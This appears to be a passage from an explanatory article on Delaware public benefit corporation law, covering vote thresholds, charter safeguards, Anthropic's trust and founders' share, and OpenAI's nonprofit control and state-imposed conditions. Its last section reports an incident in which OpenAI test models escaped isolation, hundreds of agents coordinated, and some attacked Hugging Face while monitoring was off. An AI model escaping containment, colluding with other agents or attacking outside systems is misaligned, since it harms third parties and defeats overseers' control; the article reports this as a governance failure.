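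The procedure is also too slow to stop most releases. A company has five business days to answer a request, and if it refuses, the stockholder has to sue for the records before suing over the decision. It is unclear how a court would treat a request from someone who owns too little stock to bring a balancing suit. The company could argue that an investigation would be pointless, and the stockholder could reply that the records would help them decide how to vote or persuade others to join a suit.

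### The votes to enter and leave

The duty to balance lasts only as long as the company remains a PBC. Under Delaware's original 2013 law, a PBC could give up that status only if the holders of two-thirds of each class of stock approved, including nonvoting stock. It needed the same approval to change its public benefit or to remove certain extra reporting commitments from its charter. The threshold for an existing corporation to become a PBC was higher, at 90 percent of each class, again including nonvoting stock.

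The 2013 law also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who had not voted for their company to become a PBC. Appraisal lets a stockholder have the Court of Chancery determine the fair value of their shares, which the company must then pay in cash. The right protected people who had invested for profit and whose board now also had to consider a public mission. People who had invested in a PBC for its mission had no equivalent right if the company abandoned it, and had to rely on the two-thirds vote.

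In 2015 the legislature lowered the entry vote to two-thirds through Senate Bill 75 (Delaware General Assembly, *Bill Text*). Entry and exit now both required two-thirds of the stock entitled to vote, rather than two-thirds of every class, so nonvoting stockholders could no longer block an exit. The bill also removed the special appraisal right for most stockholders of companies that were listed or had more than 2,000 registered holders.

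In July 2020 the Delaware General Assembly repealed both special votes and what remained of the special appraisal right. Skadden's *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers* (2020) confirms that the required vote fell to a majority of the outstanding shares, both for becoming a public benefit corporation and for ceasing to be one.

| Law | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to leave or change the benefit | Special appraisal right on becoming a PBC |
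|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class, voting or not | Two-thirds of each class, voting or not | Yes |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of stock entitled to vote | Two-thirds of stock entitled to vote | Yes, but rarely in listed or widely held companies |
| Since 2020 | Majority of stock entitled to vote | Majority of stock entitled to vote | No |

The 2020 amendments made it easier for ordinary companies to become PBCs. An account on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' articles, suggests that appraisal rights had deterred some companies, because converting could oblige them to pay cash to stockholders who objected. Veeva Systems, which had gone public as an ordinary corporation, became a PBC in 2021. But the legislature also lowered the vote required to give up PBC status, which made it easier for a company to drop its mission. It could have made conversion easier without changing that vote.

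Stockholders cannot start the process themselves. Under the ordinary rules for amending a charter, the board must approve and recommend the amendment before stockholders vote on it, so control of the board matters at least as much as the stockholder vote. While the company is still a PBC, the balancing requirement also applies to the board's decision to propose leaving. Directors would have to consider what the public would lose, although section 365(b) would protect almost any informed decision they made.

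Anthropic's share classes show how much the successive rules differ. Its founders hold a single Class F share, which according to Anthropic carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Under the default rule, that share alone could approve an exit the board had proposed. Under a two-thirds rule, the founders would also need about a third of everyone else's votes. Under the 2013 rule, every class would have had to approve separately, which would have given a veto to the trust, as the only holder of Class T stock, and to the business partners who hold most of the nonvoting Class N stock. A charter can require more than these defaults.

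### How a charter can protect the benefit

Section 102(b)(4) of the DGCL lets a charter require a larger vote than the statute does for any corporate action, whether the vote is by all the stock, a particular class of stock or the directors. A company that wants the pre-2020 protection can therefore write it into its charter, for example by requiring two-thirds of all votes to remove or change its public benefit.

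Section 242(b)(4) stops an ordinary majority from repealing a charter's supermajority requirement and then acting without it. If the charter requires a two-thirds vote, stockholders need the same two-thirds to change or remove that requirement.

The charter can also give a mission guardian, such as a trust or nonprofit, a special class of stock whose consent is required to change the public benefit. A percentage vote can weaken over time, because the company may issue new voting shares to investors who care less about the mission. A class veto avoids this problem because the guardian votes separately, however many other shares exist. But it works only if the guardian is independent and nobody else can remove it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that, under Anthropic's arrangements before its listing, a supermajority of its investors could terminate its trust. Such a supermajority could have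 removed the guardian first and then changed the mission.

Stronger protection also makes mistakes harder to correct. An AI company might find that its stated benefit no longer fits the technology, or that a careless phrase lets the board justify something dangerous. If any change required 90 percent of the votes, a shareholder with slightly more than 10 percent could block even an improvement and demand something in return for its support. A charter could reduce this risk by requiring a supermajority to weaken or remove the benefit, but only a majority to add safeguards. People would still disagree about which changes weaken a mission as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity.

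### What happens in a merger

A company can also lose its public benefit by merging with another. The board and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must normally approve a merger, and the surviving company's charter then governs. If a PBC merges into an ordinary corporation whose charter names no public benefit, the balancing requirement no longer applies.

Before 2020, a PBC needed a two-thirds vote for any deal that would give its stockholders shares in a corporation that was not a PBC and did not have the identical public benefit provisions. The rule did not apply when stockholders received cash, so even then a buyer could have acquired a PBC for cash with an ordinary majority vote.

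In a cash buyout, the acquired company may keep its PBC charter, but the buyer owns all the stock. The buyer can elect a new board and have the public benefit removed the next day. Even if the buyer keeps the charter unchanged, nobody else owns the stock needed to sue under section 367. Former stockholders who opposed the sale may have a right to appraisal under the general merger rules, but that would give them money without protecting the mission.

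The PBC's board can refuse to sell, and a charter can add a second check by requiring the guardian's consent to a merger. Delaware courts read special voting rights narrowly, so a veto over "any amendment" to the public benefit might not cover a merger that eliminates the charter. A careful drafter would extend the veto to changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise", to a move to another state, and to a sale of the company's main assets. Without the veto over asset sales, an AI developer could sell its models and computers to an ordinary corporation, and the public benefit would bind only the company left behind, which would no longer have any AI to develop.

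## How does Anthropic combine the form with a trust and a founders' share?

Two shares of stock largely determine who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it choose most of the board. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds the other, which carries just over half the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The trust dates from 2023, and the founders received their share when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026.

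According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), public investors paid about $81 billion in that offering, and seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. They received a claim on Anthropic's profits but very little influence over its decisions.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
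| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects most of the board, but has no general vote | None |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

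The public can buy only Class A shares. Anthropic warns these investors in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes or board elections, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

Class N stock prevents Anthropic's suppliers from voting in its elections. Amazon and Google cannot vote their large stakes on general matters, and the private buyers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom, also received Class N. Some suppliers still have influence through their contracts. Zinner points out that these govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent, though there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

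### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Its aim is to help ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances its goals as a PBC. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue them for managing it badly.

Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue the trustees, someone else must be able to enforce its purpose. For a charity, this is usually the state attorney general. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's trust agreement says the trust can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. This is an odd choice, since the trust exists to restrain the company and its investors, and neither represents the public that the trust is meant to protect.

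The trust has seats for five trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

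Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The trust's share pays nothing, so they do not profit from it when the company does well. Directors, by contrast, can own large amounts of stock and still count as disinterested under section 365(c).

But a trustee can depend on the company in other ways. In an interview for Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character. He noted that the founders helped select the original trustees, which could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

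One seat on the trust is empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left it in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic have a reason to stay on good terms with its executives, though there is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient with the company as a trustee. A waiting period of a few years between serving as a trustee and working for Anthropic would reduce this risk.

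### How many directors the trust controls

The trust can fill three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board by itself, though descriptions of the structure usually give it four. Ortutay explains that the trust also nominates a seventh director, who may have the deciding vote, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. She reports that the founders are expected to control this committee. Stockholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, in which the founders have a majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, hold two of those three seats.

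Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have independent directors oversee nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. The trust's power therefore lets a founder help block the trust's choice for the seventh seat.

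Under the simpler 2023 design, Anthropic's board had five seats, and the trust was to elect one director at first, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic later enlarged the board, and since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors. It can fill only three of those seats without anyone's consent, which is no longer a majority of the board.

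In April 2026, the trust used its power to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. He now sits on its safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But the trust can also be slow. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the trust had still not replaced Jay Kreps, a director who resigned in May, by early October. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote, so an empty trust seat strengthened management.

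### What the trustees know and may do

Anthropic's charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. loops found that, under the charter in force before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to talk to the directors, or to replace those they can, but it does not give them a veto.

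The trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially about the risks of AI and its effects on society. They have no authority to manage the company or set its strategy, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They do not approve changes to Claude's safeguards or decide which customers may use it. These limits exist because the trust chooses directors, who supervise the executives and owe their fiduciary duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, not to the trust.

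### The founders' share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a special class of stock for seven of its co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The seven are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

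The seven founders own a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, which holds the only Class F share. That share always carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, however much new stock Anthropic issues. A majority of the founders decides how to cast it, so four people can settle any question that needs an ordinary majority of stockholders. If no majority agrees, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to Class A stockholders. These include the founders, who own about 240 million Class A shares each.

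The founders' control does not depend on how much of the company they own. Their Class A shares make up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of his or her stake. That would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of his or her shares and still have a say.

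Founders can lose their place in the group if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report on a draft of the filing. Power becomes more concentrated as members leave. If only three founders remained, two of them, possibly the Amodei siblings, could direct the majority vote.

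The Class F share ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. But the board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so stockholders could replace only some of those directors in any one year. The trust would keep its seats, because its share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to be running Anthropic by then.

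Founder control is common in the technology industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is less common in that it gives control to a group rather than one person and combines that control with a trust that chooses other directors.

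The founders and the trust can each block the other from rewriting the charter through the ordinary amendment process. The board must propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the founders hold only three of the seven board seats, so they would need the support of at least one of the trust's directors or the jointly chosen seventh director. If the trust's directors proposed an amendment that the founders opposed, the founders could use the Class F share to defeat it.

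### Who can change or end the trust

The trust's power depends on both Anthropic's charter, which creates Class T stock, and the trust agreement, which governs the trustees. Someone who wanted to weaken the trust could try to change either.

Section 242(b)(2) of the Delaware General Corporation Law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that would adversely change its special rights. The trust holds all of Class T, so the founders could not use their 50.1 percent to remove its board seats this way. The charter in force just before the listing also contained a procedure for converting Class T into ordinary common stock. According to loops, the procedure required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares.

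The trust agreement offered an easier route. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. After finding no such power in the charter, loops inferred that it had to be in the agreement. By early October, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which loops thought might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways. An outsider who read only the charter would have thought the trust was much safer than it was.

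The new structure gives employees a role through Class E, which carries no vote on ordinary stockholder matters. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned class as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes its votes as covering specified protections.

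| Change | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|
| Replace a trustee whose seat is vacant | A majority of the remaining trustees, after notice to the nominating committee |
| Replace one of the trust's three directors | The trust alone |
| Replace the seventh director | The trust and the nominating committee |
| Amend the charter to reduce the rights of Class T | The board, a majority of the general vote and the trust |
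| Convert Class T to common stock (charter before the listing) | The trust and supermajorities of several share classes |
| Terminate the trust (arrangements before the listing) | A supermajority of investors |
| Overrule the trust (since the listing) | The founders and the employees, voting through Classes F and E |

Whether the employees are a good safeguard depends on the dispute. Many of them joined Anthropic because of its mission, and they know more about its models than any outside investor. They would probably resist a plan to abandon safety work. But they work for the founders, and many own stock whose value could fall if the trust held back a profitable product. Class E pays nothing, but its holders, unlike the trustees, still have a financial interest in the company.

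Anthropic defends the power to change the trust as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is reasonable, because a trust that nobody could alter might fall into the hands of careless or incompetent trustees. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. According to KSL, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But they would be under the same weak duty as the directors of any other PBC, and someone with different aims would choose most of them.

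### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic's executives want to release a model that is unusually good at designing viruses. They think its safeguards are adequate, but the trustees have read the test results and think the company should wait six months.

The trustees would first advise the executives to delay. If the executives refused, the trustees could not order them to stop and would have to take their case to the board. The trustees also could not count on formal notice, because selling access to a model is not obviously the same as transferring it.

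The board could stop the release, since Delaware law puts the company's business under its direction, but it might not be asked. Stokel-Walker found it unclear from the prospectus who has the final say over releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model, and Frazier had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. A director who shared the trustees' concern, perhaps Narasimhan or Liddell on the safety and risk committee, would then have to raise the matter and ask for a vote.

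If the founders' three directors vote to release the model, the trust's three vote to wait, and the seventh sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The trust cannot remove the seventh director unless the nominating committee agrees, and replacing its own three would not help, because they already voted to wait. Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that trustees who disagree with the board would have to replace directors and might be unable to replace most of them.

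If the seventh director sided with the trust, four directors could order the executives to delay a product release and dismiss a chief executive who refused. The founders could not use their 50.1 percent to reverse that decision, because stockholders do not vote on releases and the founders cannot remove the trust's directors. They would have to persuade one of the four directors to change sides, or persuade the employees to help them overrule the trust, which would be a very public fight.

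So the trust can stop a release only with the help of someone the founders' side has accepted. It has more influence over slower decisions, such as who should be chief executive in five years or how much to spend on security, because it can choose directors with those decisions in mind.

### Is the trust a safety body?

Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support this view. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is supposed to have, but the four current trustees are known for their work in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. All are distinguished, and Stubbs in particular is used to judging technical evidence. But none of them has spent a career studying how AI systems fail, and they would depend heavily on Anthropic's own staff for information about a dangerous model.

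In its earlier explanation, Anthropic wrote that it expected the trust to deal with "extreme events" and other long-range issues, not daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. For example, the trust could make sure that Anthropic's leaders had reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect those models from theft by foreign governments, even if a rival then reached the market first.

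This answers part of the criticism. Trustees who meet occasionally to choose directors don't need to know how to run a safety test, just as an airline's directors don't need to know how to fly. But trustees who are responsible for extreme events do need to recognise such an event, even when executives they like and respect are telling them that everything is fine. They would be more likely to do so if at least one of them had long experience of AI safety research. The vacant seat gives the trust an easy opportunity to appoint such a trustee.

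### What Anthropic tells investors

In the S-1, Anthropic calls its capital and governance structure "novel" and warns that it may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term. Those decisions could reduce the value of Class A stock. Companies often warn that a long-term investment may hurt this year's profits, but Anthropic's warning also covers the long term, which means investors may never recover these losses.

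According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic writes in the filing that it has chosen not to develop image and video generators, which could have made money, to save its computing power for research and safety. The company also limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. These are real sacrifices, although a company short of computing power might have skipped video generation for purely commercial reasons.

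The warnings also help protect the company from lawsuits, because an investor who later complains that Anthropic gave up revenue for safety will have trouble claiming to have been misled. Such an investor, if holding $2 million of stock, could still sue over how the board balanced competing interests, but could not vote the directors out.

Investors' ability to sell their shares may put more pressure on Anthropic than their votes would. The company had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, and nearly all of its total commitments were for computing power and infrastructure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience. If they lost patience and the share price fell, Anthropic would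 find it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep employees whom it pays partly in stock, and neither the trust nor the founders' share would prevent this.

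## How does OpenAI combine the form with a nonprofit parent and state conditions?

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells ChatGPT. OpenAI settled this structure in negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, whereas Anthropic designed its trust itself. The attorneys general attached conditions they can enforce in court, so OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has a nonprofit parent that public officials can sue over its mission.

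### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI's business used to be a limited liability company (LLC) that the nonprofit managed. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a PBC run the business and that the nonprofit become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. It changed the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise".

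The revised deal closed on October 28, 2025. It turned the LLC into a PBC, removed the profit caps and gave all investors ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

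Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's first tax filing since the deal. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in stock and rights to another $26.8 billion. It had started the year with about $14 million. The Foundation gave up all the profits above the caps, so these figures don't prove that it got a fair price. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group that campaigned against the original plan, points out that OpenAI has not fully disclosed the caps or the terms of the warrant.

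The Foundation controls the PBC's board through special Class N stock, not its 26 percent stake. This stock, which is unrelated to Anthropic's nonvoting Class N, gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint directors. The Foundation can also remove them. Outside investors and employees own the other 74 percent, which Fortune (2026) described as control the nonprofit had "ceded". Other stockholders can remove directors only with a two-thirds vote, and they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26 percent against a removal, they would need about nine-tenths of all the other stock, and the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

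This is a stronger position than that of Anthropic's trust, which can fill only three of seven board seats by itself. But when the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the PBC's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI gives avoiding "fragmented governance" as one reason for the overlap. These seven people must serve the mission as Foundation directors and balance it against stockholders' returns as PBC directors. If they did the second job badly, they would have to remove themselves from the PBC's board.

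Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit board's brief dismissal of Altman in November 2023. His criticism applies better to the present arrangement, in which hardly anyone on the Foundation's board is independent of the company it oversees.

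The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, and its warrant pays off only if the company grows enormously. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions towards releasing models quickly. The temptation is weaker because the money would go to charity rather than to the directors, but directors who want to cure diseases may still find it hard to turn down billions of dollars for that work.

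### Why two attorneys general had a say

Attorneys general supervise charities, which have no stockholders to sue their directors, but have no role in enforcing an ordinary PBC's balancing requirement. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, so both attorneys general had authority over it.

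Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise on the finances. She wanted to establish whether the nonprofit would keep control, get a fair share of the company and have access to its technology, and whether investors' interests would dilute the nonprofit's mission.

An attorney general who oversees a charity can reach only what the charity itself controls. In a May 2025 letter to both attorneys general, Not For Private Gain argued that weak nonprofit control would mean weak public oversight. If the Foundation had become an ordinary minority stockholder, the attorneys general could have examined how it spent its money but not how OpenAI tested its models. The Foundation's power over the board therefore matters more to public oversight than the size of its stake.

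Section 363 of the DGCL also affected the design because it bars nonprofits without stock from merging with PBCs. In such a merger, the nonprofit could disappear and its assets pass to the PBC, leaving no charity for the attorneys general to supervise. Because of the ban, OpenAI needed a structure with two corporations. But section 363 does not require the nonprofit to keep control of the business, or to receive any particular price for giving it up. The December 2024 plan would also have kept a separate nonprofit, so section 363 would not have stopped it, and the attorneys general instead used charity law to secure nonprofit control.

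### What the conditions require

Jennings set out her conditions in a Statement of No Objection. California Attorney General Rob Bonta set out nearly the same conditions in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The PBC's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The ordinary balancing requirement still covers everything else, such as the price of a ChatGPT subscription. Many decisions involve both. For example, delaying a model by three months could make it safer but cost billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI has not published its view of where the boundary lies, though the memorandum partly settles it by counting everything the Foundation's safety committee does as a safety and security issue.

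The PBC's mission must match the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Fortune reports that OpenAI dropped all mention of safety from the mission statement in its tax filing, but that wording does not change the duty.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can demand safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a PBC director, but he may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The other committee members can sit on both boards.

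**Separate directors.** Within a year of the deal, at least one more Foundation director had to stay off the PBC's board.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a serious reduction of its Class N rights, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count as filed until it is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Neither state has a veto, so an attorney general who objects would have to go to court during the notice period.

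The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or its material assets, or issue most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors. It also needs approval to weaken the Class N rights "by way of merger or otherwise". Vetoes of this kind often fail to cover changes made through a merger.

| Condition | Who can enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Mission only on safety | The Foundation, PBC stockholders and, indirectly, the attorneys general | The Foundation can replace directors. Stockholders can sue directors for breaking the charter. The attorneys general can sue the Foundation for tolerating a breach. |
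| Power to halt releases | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation can sue the PBC under the contract or replace its directors. The attorneys general can act if the committee neglects its duty. |
| A second separate director | The attorneys general | California can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. Delaware would most likely use its Court of Chancery. |
| Advance notice | The attorneys general | They can ask the same courts to block or undo a transaction. |

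It is unclear how much stock a person would need to enforce the mission-only clause. The minimum holding in section 367 applies to lawsuits over the balancing requirement, and a stockholder could argue that it does not apply to a lawsuit over a charter clause that forbids balancing. Users, employees and victims of an accident almost certainly cannot enforce the California memorandum, which applies only to its parties.

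Enforcement therefore depends heavily on two elected officials with many other responsibilities. They have good access to information. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings's remark about her office in the Financial Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", but a successor might be more reluctant to sue. The attorney general and the nonprofit can also agree to end the California memorandum without the public's consent.

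The PBC must also publish and follow the "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles separate from its legal charter, but this condition is weaker than it looks. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Not For Private Gain notes that this promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The attorneys general could still complain if OpenAI abandoned the promise, but it would be hard to prove that a particular rival had come close enough to trigger it.

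### Can a charter tell directors to ignore stockholders' returns?

Section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance three interests, including stockholders' financial interests, but OpenAI's charter forbids its directors to consider those financial interests when making decisions about safety. The two rules appear to conflict, and no court has seriously tested the charter clause.

OpenAI's defence would start with section 141(a) of the DGCL, which the California memorandum cites. That section puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board unless the DGCL or the charter provides otherwise. If the charter provides otherwise, the board's statutory powers and duties apply "to such extent" as the charter states. Balancing is one of those duties, so a charter could arguably narrow it. Investors would have difficulty claiming surprise, because the clause was in the charter when they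 received their stock.

A court could also avoid the conflict by reading section 365(a) as a rule about managing the company as a whole. OpenAI's directors consider stockholders' returns when they set prices, hire staff and build data centres, and disregard those returns for one kind of decision. The court could then treat the clause as one way of striking the balance that the section requires.

Delaware gives LLCs much more freedom than corporations to change fiduciary duties. An LLC agreement can rewrite or remove its managers' fiduciary duties, while section 102(b)(1) allows a corporation's charter to regulate directors' powers only in ways that are not "contrary to the laws of this State". Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter nevertheless assumed that a charter could modify the default duties of a PBC's directors, as the operating agreement of OpenAI's old LLC had done for its managers.

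A stockholder challenging the clause would have two other good arguments from the text. First, section 361 gives the PBC rules priority where they differ from the rest of the DGCL, so section 365(a) should override section 141(a). Second, section 365(c), on directors' liability, lets the charter provide otherwise, and the legislature could have put the same exception in section 365(a) but didn't. Also, companies mostly use the exception in section 141(a) to give a decision to someone other than the board, which is different from changing whose interests the board must consider.

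On the wording alone, the stockholder has the better case. A judge might still uphold the clause, because the investors accepted it and the statute exists to let companies commit themselves to a mission. The Delaware attorney general's demand for the clause may carry some weight, but it would not bind the court.

Losing the clause would do little harm to a cautious board, because section 365(b) protects almost any informed and disinterested decision to hold back a model. However, the board's minutes would show that the directors had followed the charter and deliberately ignored stockholders' returns, which is the clearest kind of breach of section 365(a). A court could order them to reconsider with those returns in mind, but they could then make the same decision again.

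If the clause were removed, the greater loss would be its restraint on a careless board. Under the clause, directors violate the charter if they release a doubtful model because they need the revenue. The ordinary balancing test alone would almost certainly allow this.

The committee's power to halt releases has a stronger legal basis than the mission-only clause. Its members act as directors of a nonprofit, so section 365 does not apply to them. Their approval right over the PBC comes from a contract, and since 2024 section 122(18) of the DGCL has expressly allowed a corporation to give a stockholder such rights. If a court struck down the mission-only clause, the committee could still stop a release.

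### Have OpenAI and the Foundation kept the conditions?

The fullest public assessment is a September 2026 review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a critic of the restructuring. It found clear compliance with several conditions, including those on the Foundation's power over the board and the committee's power to halt releases. It could only presume compliance with many others because OpenAI has published so little about them. It judged three to be potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent.

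Some of the best evidence about the committee comes from a federal lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, filed against Altman and OpenAI in 2024. He accused them of abandoning the charity's mission for private gain. At the trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. So the committee has real power, although the public does not know what worried it or how long the delays lasted.

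Testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less reassuring. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". This is accurate about who does the research, but it omits the nonprofit's responsibility under the state conditions for overseeing safety.

Musk's case does little to settle how the new structure works, because he filed it the year before the conditions existed and his complaint was about OpenAI's founding promises. The California Attorney General also specified that the memorandum does not determine either party's rights in other litigation. The case leaves open whether the mission-only clause is valid, whether directors have obeyed it, and whether anyone other than the attorneys general and stockholders could enforce it.

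The most serious test so far came from a security failure. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

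One warning had come on June 27, when OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Another came on July 4, when the agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later. OpenAI's systems for monitoring its models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

This looks like poor safety management, but it does not prove that anyone broke the mission-only rule. That rule governs what directors may consider, and employees made the known decisions. A plaintiff would need evidence that directors knew about the risk and let commercial interests influence their response. The incident is stronger evidence of a gap in the committee's oversight. A veto over releases cannot prevent harm from a model that escapes during testing. The committee may also review how OpenAI develops its models, but it is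 not publicly known whether anyone told it about the earlier escapes.

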